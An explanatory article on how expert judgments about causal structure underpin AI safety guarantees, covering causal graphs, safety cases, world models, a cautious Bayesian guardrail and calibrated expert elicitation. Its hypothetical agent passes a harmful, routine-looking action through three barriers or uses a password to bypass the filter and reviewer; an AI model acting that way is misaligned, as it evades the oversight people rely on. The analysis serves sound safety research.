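# How reliable expert assumptions about structure are in AI safety guarantees

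## What a structural assumption is and where a safety guarantee uses one

An argument that an AI system is safe needs premises about quantities, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request. It also needs premises about what depends on what, such as whether the filter's misses are related to the mistakes of the person who checks its output, or whether harm can arise by a route nobody has listed. A structural assumption is a claim about which variables an outcome depends on and which it does not, leaving aside how strong each dependence is. Engineers can often measure the quantities, but the structure usually comes from people who know the system. If they are wrong about it, the conclusion may be wrong even when everything else has been measured carefully.

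### Structure and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to distinguish structure from equations. The structure is which things depend on which. The gas level depends on whether someone has connected the gas and where the knob is set, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and whether anyone put the meat on. The equations give the form of each dependence, such as a low flame producing rare meat and a high flame producing well-done meat. A cook could have the right structure but the wrong equations because this particular grill runs hot, or could fit the equations very precisely but leave a cause out of the structure.

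A causal graph records only the structure. It consists of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for a direct influence. Following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself, which is why the graph is also called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). A variable's parents are the variables with an arrow straight into it. The flame's parents are the gas level and the igniter. The knob is not a parent, since it acts on the flame only through the gas level. If the modeller dropped the gas level from the graph, the knob would become a parent, so whether an influence counts as direct depends on which variables the modeller includes.

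These graphs are useful for probability because they represent conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y gives no further information about X. In symbols, P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) for all values y and z that can occur together. The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates this in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* with a pavement. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. Knowing that it rained helps predict whether the pavement is slippery, but it doesn't help someone who already knows that the pavement is wet. Extra knowledge can also create a dependence. Rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season, but they become dependent once the pavement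 is also known to be wet, because ruling out rain then makes the sprinkler a more likely explanation.

A Bayesian network is a causal graph together with the probability of each variable given its parents. Those pieces are enough to fix the probability of every combination of values, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives this in a few lines. Number the variables so that causes come before effects. The ordinary rules of probability then give, for any variables whatever,

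P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1) × P(X2 | X1) × … × P(Xn | X1, …, Xn−1).

Each factor here depends on everything that came earlier. The Markov condition is the assumption that a variable, given its parents, is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. Under that assumption the modeller may delete from each factor all the earlier variables except the parents, which leaves

P(X1, …, Xn) = the product, over all i, of P(Xi | parents of Xi).

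For the pavement, the product is P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet). A full table for n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ entries, and a product like this can require far fewer. The reduction comes entirely from deleting variables from the conditions, and each deletion is a claim that the deleted variable makes no difference once the remaining ones are known.

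An expert's structural assumption depends on what that expert knows. Pearl chose the name "Bayesian network" partly to emphasise "the subjective nature of the input information". *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) defines two quantities as independent for an expert if learning about one would not change the expert's beliefs about the other. A colleague who knows different things may disagree without either of them making a logical mistake. A safety argument needs the stronger claim that the failures really are unrelated in the world. An expert's belief that they are unrelated is evidence for this claim, but we don't know how good that evidence is until somebody checks.

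Pearl gives a reason for optimism. People find it hard to judge independence directly, but they find causes much easier to judge and can infer independence from them. For example, once we know whether a pavement is wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't help us predict whether it is slippery, because rain makes the pavement slippery by making it wet. Pearl invites the reader to build the same graph in an order that ignores causation (slipperiness first, then season, sprinkler, rain and finally wetness), and the judgments become awkward. This seems right, but it is a thought exercise about a familiar pavement. People may find such questions easy to answer about an unfamiliar system and still answer them incorrectly.

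### Why the missing arrow is the strong claim

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph commits the modeller to more than drawing one does. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (Textor, 2015), the manual for a program that analyses such graphs, explains that an arrow from X to Y means only that X might affect Y, and that the modeller should omit it only when certain that X has no direct effect on Y. An arrow therefore allows an effect of any strength, including zero, while a missing arrow fixes it at exactly zero. An unnecessary arrow gives the modeller more numbers to estimate, but it does not make the graph false. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) accordingly says that a diagram's substantive assumptions lie in its missing links, and calls them "negative causal assertions".

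Usage varies a little here. For Bollen and Pearl (2012), in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, an arrow usually represents the assumption that an effect is not zero. They still class this as a weak assumption, because it leaves an infinite range of values open, and they class an assumption of zero as a strong one. In their simplest example, four variables form a chain, each influencing the next. The diagram has three arrows, but anyone who adopts it also makes fifteen strong assumptions that are not drawn. Nine are that the other possible effects among the variables are zero, and six are that the leftover influences on each variable are uncorrelated with those on every other.

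In practice, researchers sometimes leave an arrow out of a graph without being certain that there is no effect. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) sets out a graph of risk factors for cardiovascular disease. The paper acknowledges that a missing arrow usually means no direct effect, but it omits arrows wherever the literature offers no evidence of one. For instance, the graph has no arrow from blood pressure to body mass index because the researchers knew of no evidence that changing the first changes the second. That omission is probably harmless. But the paper defines a total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects in the graph, so a missing arrow adds nothing to the sum, and an effect for which no evidence was found is treated as zero.

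### Four ways to get the structure wrong

Structural errors come in four kinds, and everyday examples are enough to tell them apart.

- A variable left out: the model of the grill has no variable for oxygen, so it predicts a flame where there is no air.
- An arrow left out: the graph runs from smoking to tar in the lungs to cancer, but smoke also causes cancer by a route that bypasses the tar.
- An arrow reversed: the graph shows giving up smoking as a cause of illness, when in fact early symptoms led people to give up.
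- A common cause left out: the graph has an arrow from carrying matches to lung cancer and no variable for smoking, which leads to both.

A missing common cause is, strictly, also a missing variable, but it has its own entry because it does a different kind of damage. Modellers lump each variable's countless minor influences together as noise, which Pearl's 1995 account allows as long as each influence affects only one variable. A factor that influences two or more has to go into the graph, even if nobody can measure it. Lack of oxygen affects only the flame, so omitting it spoils the predictions for the flame and whatever depends on it. Omitting smoking makes it look as if one of its effects caused another or, if the modeller draws no arrow between them, makes them look unrelated when they are not. By the convention of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showing no hidden common cause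 behind two variables amounts to claiming that none exists, which is as strong a claim as a missing arrow.

Even a small graph depends on several of these claims. *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)* (Haber, Wood and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that takes an analyst's graph, adds or reverses arrows, and keeps every variant that would change how the analyst should estimate the effect or what the estimate means. Haber and colleagues apply it to about the simplest graph an epidemiologist would use, with an exposure, an outcome, and one measured variable that influences both. They also include one further common cause that the analyst knows about but left out. The procedure produces five rival graphs. Two add a common cause missing from the analyst's graph, either the known one or an unknown one. The other three reverse arrows. In one, the outcome causes the exposure; in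 another, the measured variable is a consequence of the exposure; and in the third, it is a consequence of both exposure and outcome. The procedure generates these rivals mechanically, but Haber and colleagues want the analyst to justify dismissing each one as negligible or impossible, which again takes expert judgment.

### An example with three barriers

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. Suppose a harmful action by an agent takes effect only if three barriers all fail: the model's training doesn't prevent it from attempting the action, an automated filter doesn't block the action, and a human reviewer approves it.

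The graph has four yes-or-no variables. T is "training fails and the model attempts the action", F is "the filter would pass it", R is "the reviewer would approve it", and H is "harm reaches the world". Three arrows run into H, one each from T, F and R, and there are no others. The factorisation is

P(T, F, R, H) = P(T) × P(F) × P(R) × P(H | T, F, R),

where the last factor is one if all three barriers fail and zero otherwise. T, F and R have no parents, so each stands alone in the product. That is a large assumption. It means that no barrier's failure has any influence on another's, and that nothing outside the graph bears on two of them at once.

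Now add a common cause, C: the harmful action looks like routine work. Deleting a set of backups, say, may closely resemble an ordinary clean-up. The developers' training examples may have included few actions like it marked as harmful, so the model attempts it. The filter's designers may have drawn on similar examples, so the filter passes it. The reviewer sees nothing odd. In the new graph three arrows run from C, to T, F and R, and the three arrows into H stay as they were. The factorisation becomes

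P(C, T, F, R, H) = P(C) × P(T | C) × P(F | C) × P(R | C) × P(H | T, F, R).

The barriers are now independent only given C. If C is unknown, the filter passing a harmful action is some evidence that the action was well disguised, and therefore that the reviewer is more likely than usual to miss it. Each barrier may have the same failure rate in both graphs. In that case, testing the barriers one at a time would not help determine which graph is right, although the probability that all three fail together can differ greatly between them.

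The other errors can occur here too. If the reviewer relaxes on seeing that the filter has passed an action, there should be an arrow from F to R. If the agent holds a password that lets it act without going through the filter or the reviewer, H has a parent that is missing from the graph. Engineers might also retrain the filter on the reviewer's past approvals, so that it picks up the reviewer's blind spots. The influence then runs mostly from R to F, and a designer who draws the arrow from F to R has it backwards.

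### Where people supply the structure

A developer who relied on the three barriers would probably present the argument in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases.

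Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that is supposedly too weak to do catastrophic harm. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument splits the claim that the model is too weak into a set of capability "red lines", and the evidence is meant to show that the model crosses none of them. Part of that evidence comes from consulting experts on where the red lines should lie. The structural assumption, which rests on human judgment, is that catastrophic harm would require the capabilities on the list. Test results can show that the model stays below each line, but not that the list is complete. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sound, but they do want developers to state their assumptions openly.

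A quantitative guarantee is a proof that the system meets a safety requirement, or a bound on the probability that it does not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds it from a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification. The check is relative to the world model, so if the model's causal graph is missing an arrow, even a flawless proof does not establish that the system is safe in the real world. One option the paper describes for the world model is a set of probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted by machine learning, which human domain experts audit in full. The auditors would then be vouching both for the arrows in the graphs and for the absence of any others.

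The same paper discusses fault trees, which engineers use to trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. If two redundant parts fail independently, the engineer may multiply their failure rates. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that this rule could apply to a car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor, or to a group of models that screens for malicious inputs. The rule's independence condition is the same assumption as the absence of C from the three-barrier graph, and multiplying the rates does not test it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes probabilistic causal models among the routes to guaranteed safety, but still describes world models as challenging to construct.

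There are three main views on how far a safety guarantee can rely on structural assumptions from experts. Dalrymple and colleagues think that a causal model can support a quantitative guarantee if domain experts have audited all of it. Specialists in structured expert elicitation would trust experts once somebody has measured their accuracy on questions with known answers. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as probabilities and combining them. The most sceptical view is that a safety argument should not rely on failures being independent until someone produces evidence that they are.

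## The view that models audited by experts can support a guarantee

Testing shows only how an AI system behaves on the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They want AI safety to improve as bridge safety did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of the structures they were building.

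Guaranteed safe AI combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification also sets how much risk society will accept. The verifier may give a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. All of these results are relative to the world model, so the definition also requires the model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. The verifier can't check this structural assumption about completeness because it has only the model to work with.

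How much the model has to cover depends on the task. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, the model needs to cover the inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do. For an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the model has to relate molecular structure to disease.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked.

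- Level 0: there is no world model, and the assumptions sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test it by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as published ones.
- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly drafted by machine learning, which human domain experts audit in full.
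- Level 4: the models come with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: there is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Expert judgment about structure matters most at Level 3. At Level 2 the experts' models serve as spot checks, and at Level 4 physics replaces much of the expert judgment. Most of the auditors' work is vouching for the arrows that are absent from the graph. A graph of 50 variables has 1,225 pairs. If it contains 150 arrows, the auditors must be willing to say that neither variable directly affects the other in each of the remaining 1,075 pairs. They must also ask which variables are missing from the graph.

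Engineers could also write the model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues think this would give the best understanding of its assumptions, and they cite controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, where engineers know or control the surroundings. They place such models at Level 4 or 5, which seems high given that Level 4 requires a proof from physics. But they concede that a model written entirely by hand may not be accurate enough for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. Machine learning would then have to produce the model, perhaps with a language model writing it as a program, and the experts would have to audit a model they did not write.

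People are especially hard to model. The paper calls it "dubious" to presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. It instead proposes specifying a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring a proof of safety for every one of them. In the three-barrier example, the proof would have to hold even if the reviewer approved everything. The guarantee would then not depend on any assumption about how the reviewer's mistakes relate to the filter's, but having a reviewer would not strengthen it.

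Dalrymple was at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, which took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over the specialised labour of formal proof. AI has since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the verifier looks more attainable now. This progress does little for the world model, because no proof checker can establish that a causal graph matches the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe it as an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the whole programme. Two papers from 2026, discussed below, prove narrower results about network defence and database transactions, and both depend on conditions that somebody has to vouch for.

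### Why write the model down

The main argument for an explicit model is that people can read it, dispute it and correct it. Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and its developer concludes that it fails less than about once in a million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this may stop being true if other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. The developer's conclusion assumes that they won't, but nobody has had to write that assumption down. In a causal graph it would be a missing arrow from the presence of autonomous cars to the way other people drive, which a regulator could point to. Developers in other safety-critical industries already have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures so that regulators can challenge them.

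A mathematical result also casts doubt on whether watching an AI can replace modelling. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment, assuming that the agent follows some internal causal model and picks whatever that model rates best. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how each of two treatments affects patients. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different internal models fit everything observed so far. For the new patients, the first predicts good outcomes for 80% on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0, while the second predicts 40% on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0. The AI's past behaviour therefore doesn't reveal which treatment it will choose for them.

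They also prove that, in general, if the agent learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, an observer cannot rule out any of the agent's choices, however much past behaviour they have seen. More information and structural assumptions both help. In the medical example, the bounds tighten if the observer can assume that, once a further variable is known, no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and the outcome.

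Bellot and colleagues take their results as support for designing and inferring world models, citing the guaranteed safe AI paper among others. The results support that paper's proposal only indirectly, because the theorems concern the model inside the agent, whereas the proposal checks the agent's outputs against a separate, external model, whatever the agent believes. The theorems give a reason not to rely on behaviour alone, but they don't show that a model written or audited by experts would be correct. The sharper predictions also need a structural assumption that someone has to supply.

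### What a proof about a model leaves open

The obvious objection is that the model may be wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that a DNA screening system never approves a sequence that the world model classes as dangerous. If the model omits one of the routes by which a molecule can harm human cells, the proof remains valid, but the system can approve a sequence that causes harm by that route. Moving to Level 4 would not remove the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

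They consider a version of this objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately, and reply first that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000 and n is 1,000, the formula puts the probability of no error at about 90%. The formula is sound if ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that the earlier steps went well. But ε is hard to find, because an arrow missing from the model may make no difference for thousands of steps and then matter the first time conditions change. A good record therefore does not establish that ε is small.

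Another reply is that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because an AI planning to cause harm needs an accurate model of only one route to it, while a guarantee needs a model that is accurate about every route. Auditors also can't use an accurate model inside an AI unless they can read it.

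The best defense offered for this view is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model only makes them visible. This is a good answer to people who object to formal guarantees but accept testing. It doesn't show that any particular guarantee deserves belief, though, and people may trust a guess more when it supports a proof than when it supports a test report.

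The paper also recommends monitoring the system while it runs, handing control to a trusted backup if observations contradict the model, and deploying the system for limited periods between checks. These measures should help with errors that give some warning. In the three-barrier example, an unnoticed common cause might give no warning until all three barriers fail together, unless the developer tests them on the same disguised actions.

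Other researchers have tried to weaken the requirement itself, so that a guarantee can survive some error in the structure.

### Keeping many models and heeding the cautious ones

Bengio and colleagues begin by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous could be wrong, because the member with the correct theory may be in the minority. The committee can guard against this by using the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, since the true probability cannot be higher. But a single alarmist could then block every action, so the next step is to weigh each theory by how plausible it is given the data.

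Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the system updates by Bayes' rule as data D arrive. The posterior, P(theory | D), is proportional to P(theory) × P(D | theory). Suppose that the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, that there are at most countably many theories, and that no two make the same predictions. If the true theory has a prior above zero, it eventually becomes the most probable. Let t be the true theory, and let c, the cautious theory, be the one with the largest product of posterior w and predicted harm h. By definition, w(c)h(c) ≥ w(t)h(t). Once the true theory has the largest posterior, w(t) ≥ w(c), so h(c) ≥ h(t) and the cautious theory does not underestimate the harm. The theorem establishes this result after enough data but does not specify how much is needed.

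An agent's observations are rarely independent, since its own actions affect what it sees next. For that case the paper uses a weaker fact: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Rank the theories by posterior, and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If

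α < δ × P(true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. The reason is that its posterior stays above α, and the combined posterior it has to be compared with is never more than one. So, with the same probability, at every time and for every action,

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, theory) among the theories kept.

The three-barrier example shows how this works for structural error. Suppose each barrier fails on 1% of harmful actions. On the graph with no common cause, all three fail together one time in a million. In a rival graph, 1% of harmful actions look like routine work, and each barrier fails on 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The individual failure rates are almost the same, but all three barriers fail together about 0.7% of the time. If the developer gives the rival graph a probability of 1%, the weighted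 average of the two joint failure rates is about 0.007%. The cautious rule gives 0.7% as long as it keeps the rival graph, and with δ at 5% the theorem requires an α below 0.0005. Testing the barriers separately would hardly change the probabilities of the two graphs, so the rule would keep giving 0.7% until someone tested the barriers together.

The rule can also handle doubt about whether the record of harm is accurate. While harm is recorded accurately, the theory that a variable tracks harm and the theory that it tracks recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the rule is very likely to keep both. If tampering with the record is harmful under the first theory, the system can refuse an action that would tamper with it.

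Bengio and colleagues used a simulated game to measure how much reward an agent loses when a guardrail makes it more cautious. The agent chooses among ten options with random rewards, and a reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and ends the game. The agent knows the features of each option but not which features produce reward, and it starts with 1,024 equally likely theories. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In a separate run without rejections, a large α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, the theorem needs α below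 about 0.00005, where the agent does very little. The bound is conservative, however, and for larger α the guardrail overestimated harm considerably more often than the theorem guarantees.

The remaining structural assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. In the game, the experimenters put it there. If its prior is zero, no positive α satisfies the condition, and nobody can calculate the right α without knowing the prior of the true theory, which they have not identified. With independent data, a system that lacks the true theory settles on the theories whose predictions are closest to it. A theory could come very close on everyday observations and still omit a rare route to harm, such as a password that lets the agent bypass the filter. Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong,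 so that no single theory has to be right about everything, but they list this as an open problem.

Even so, the approach gives experts an easier job than a Level 3 audit does. They have to make sure that no plausible graph is missing, rather than certify one graph as correct. Adding a graph that turns out to be false only leads to some unnecessary caution.

### Assuming a bounded rate of wrong arrows

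Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, accept that their causal graph will contain mistakes and assume a limit on them. To defend a computer network, their system learns the graph from security records, optionally with some arrows required or forbidden in advance. It then turns the graph into a map of permitted steps from an alert, through gathering evidence, to an action such as disconnecting a machine.

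Let ρ be the highest probability, at any step, that the system takes an invalid step, meaning one that its map permits but the true map does not. Adding up the probabilities over T steps shows that the expected number of invalid steps is at most ρT. If ρ is 0.1% and an investigation takes 20 steps, the expected number is at most 0.02, so the chance of at least one invalid step is at most 2%.

The result is correct, but most of the difficulty is in showing that ρ is small. Zhang and colleagues assume that a proportion ε of the arrows is wrong and, separately, that these errors affect only a limited fraction of the permitted steps. Neither assumption makes ρ small. If one arrow in a hundred is wrong but every investigation has to pass through it, then ρ is 100%. The system also learns by trial and error which steps earn the most reward, so it may come to favour a step that the true map would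 forbid, and an attacker could try to steer it towards one. The guarantee depends on whether the arrows the system uses are correct, which an error rate for the whole graph doesn't measure.

The theorem also counts only steps that the map wrongly permits. If the map wrongly forbids a step, the defender may be unable to isolate an infected machine when it should, but this does not count as a violation. If the underlying causal graph is missing an arrow, the system may instead act too early, because it permits a step once it has checked the causes listed for it. That error would count towards ρ, but nobody could measure it without knowing the true graph.

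Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem depends on the quality of the learned graph and is no "global safety proof". In their experiment on a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, the system had a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. That is a good result for detecting attacks, but it is not an estimate of ρ. Getting the same kind of bound for a graph drawn by experts would require knowing how often experts get arrows wrong and whether those arrows matter for safety.

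### Including too many dependencies on purpose

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one, so a cautious modeller could include every doubtful dependency. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a result of this kind for AI agents that change databases. Its example is a purchasing agent that reads the stock level, a vendor's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval, reasons for a few seconds, and submits an order. Any of these inputs may change while the agent reasons. A gate therefore lists everything the agent was shown and, in the strict version, lets the order through only if all of it still holds when the order takes effect. The gate does not determine which inputs actually influenced the agent.

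Listing an irrelevant condition leaves the theorem valid and, at worst, makes the gate refuse an order it could have allowed. But if the list omits a relevant condition, the theorem no longer applies to that order, and the gate may let it through. Two runs can be identical in everything the gate checks even though the unlisted condition still holds in one and has lapsed in the other, so a gate that accepts the valid order also accepts the invalid one. This could happen if the gate checks that the certificate file is unchanged but not whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate.

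A strict gate blocks more orders as the list of inputs grows. If each listed input has a 1% chance of changing while the agent reasons, and the changes are independent, the gate blocks about 10% of orders with 10 inputs and about 63% with 100. In He and Yu's tests, when inputs had changed for 20% of transactions, the strict gate let 80.1% through. A looser version, which checks whether the order is still acceptable given the new inputs, let 92.8% through.

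For the looser version, He and Yu report that their prototype gave the correct answer in all 28 test scenarios. In one, it approved an order for 60 units with an existing exposure of 45 and a cap of 80, on the grounds that 60 + 45 ≤ 80. But 60 + 45 is 105, and elsewhere they use the same three numbers as an example of an order the gate must refuse. This casts doubt on the test results, though not on the argument about omitted dependencies.

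The idea only partly carries over to causal graphs. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables assumes no conditional independence among them, so it cannot be wrong about that. With such a graph, the developer of the three barriers could no longer multiply three separate failure rates and would have to find out how often the reviewer approves harmful actions that the filter has passed, which is more work but a better test. But adding arrows does not settle their direction. A causal graph has no loops, so it cannot include arrows both from the filter to the reviewer and from the reviewer to the filter. If the chosen direction is wrong, a fully connected graph can match every observed frequency and still give the wrong answer about what would happen if engineers changed the filter.

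Extra arrows also can't make up for a missing variable. He and Yu can aim for a complete list because they assume that every input reaches the agent through a channel they control, and they exclude from the guarantee whatever the underlying model already knows from its training. Nobody has such control over the causes of harm in the outside world. Even experts who include every doubtful arrow will leave out variables they haven't thought of, and researchers can measure how often this happens.

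## The view that experts can be trusted once their accuracy is measured

Specialists in expert elicitation argue that some decisions can't wait for data, so they will depend on somebody's judgment. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, call the use of such judgment "inevitable" in science, engineering and decision making. On this view, organisers should collect the judgments formally and check them against facts wherever facts are available.

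The nuclear industry came to this view gradually. A 1975 study of reactor risk for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used expert judgment only semi-formally, and many people distrusted it. According to Werner and colleagues' 2018 guide, interest revived after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the Commission's later studies followed a protocol that outsiders could trace.

According to *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008), the approach suits questions about quantities that nobody can measure directly but for which related measurements exist. Nobody will test how much of a poison kills a person, for example, but toxicologists have results for other species. Such results supply the seed questions, which are questions whose answers the organisers know or will learn. For the three-barrier agent, a seed question might be how many of 200 disguised actions the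 filter let through in a test whose results the experts haven't seen.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology. It works as follows.

1. The organisers write the questions they need answered and add seed questions from the same field, often about ten.
2. For each quantity, every expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below.
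3. The organisers score each expert's seed answers for calibration (whether the stated probabilities match what happened) and for information (how narrow the ranges are).
4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and they give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off.
5. They use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions. They do this for the seed questions too, so the combined answer also gets a score.

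An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth falls into these bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Suppose that, over N seed questions, it actually falls into them in shares s = (s1, s2, s3, s4). The organisers compute

2N × the sum, over the four bins, of s ln(s / p),

where an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the chance that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least this large. This is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were accurate would do this badly or worse by bad luck.

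For example, an expert answers ten questions, and the true answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the four bins. Each outer bin contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or about 0.538, and each inner bin contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or about −0.162. The four contributions sum to 0.751. Multiplying that by 20 gives 15.0, which corresponds to a score of about 0.002. The expert's 90% ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, when one miss would be normal. True answers falling 0, 5, 5 and 0 would score 0.55, and the best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for 1, 4, 4 and 1.

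The test is lenient with only ten questions. An expert whose answers fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 across the four intervals has missed with four of ten 90% ranges, yet still scores 0.10, above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. The test becomes much stricter as questions are added. With 20 questions and the same shares as in the worked example, the score drops from about 0.002 to about 0.000001. Cooke and Goossens therefore adjust for the number of questions before comparing scores from different studies.

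Experts who give very wide ranges can score well on calibration, so the model also rewards narrow ranges. The information score compares an expert's distribution with a reference distribution, usually spread evenly over an interval slightly wider than all the experts' answers. It is the sum of p ln(p / r) over the bins, where p is the probability the expert gives a bin and r is the share of the interval the bin covers. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. This fits Cooke's rule of thumb in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* that doubling the information score roughly means halving the range.

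Calibration dominates the weights because it varies far more than information does. Suppose the expert in the worked example had an information score of 2, and a colleague scored 0.55 for calibration and 1 for information. The first expert would get less than 1% of the weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions. Cooke proved that, in the long run, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they believe.

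The calibration score relies on its own structural assumption that the seed questions are independent tests, which may not hold. In a study of property investment, the 16 seed questions covered office rents in four Dutch cities over four quarters. Rents in one city presumably don't change much from one quarter to the next, and the four cities share an economy, so an expert who misjudged the market once could have gotten many answers wrong for the same reason. The 16 answers may therefore contain much less evidence than the formula assumes.

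### IDEA, SHELF and Delphi

Other procedures let the experts learn from one another. In Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, the experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague.

The IDEA protocol is named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert researches the question and gives a private estimate. The group then discusses the estimates, mainly to share evidence and settle what the question means, and each expert privately gives a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically and can use seed questions to score the experts.

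In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the experts also begin with private judgments, but a facilitator then helps them agree on one distribution. It should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and the experts don't have to believe it personally. SHELF doesn't rely on seed questions, so its quality depends on the facilitator and the discussion.

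Discussion among experts can bring out a fact that only one of them knows, but it can also make them conform. *Decoupled Copula Models* (Save, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, lists social pressure and loss of independence among the risks. There seems to be a good case for discussing structural assumptions, since averaging experts' numbers can't add a variable that only one of them has thought of.

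### What the seed questions have found

Most individual experts do badly when their calibration is tested. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies carried out since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions on subjects such as volcanoes, food-borne disease and air traffic control. Cooke reports in a supplement to the paper that only 140 of the 530 experts, about 26%, scored above 5% for calibration, which is a lenient threshold. Reputation doesn't seem to help in choosing the good ones. Cooke writes in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

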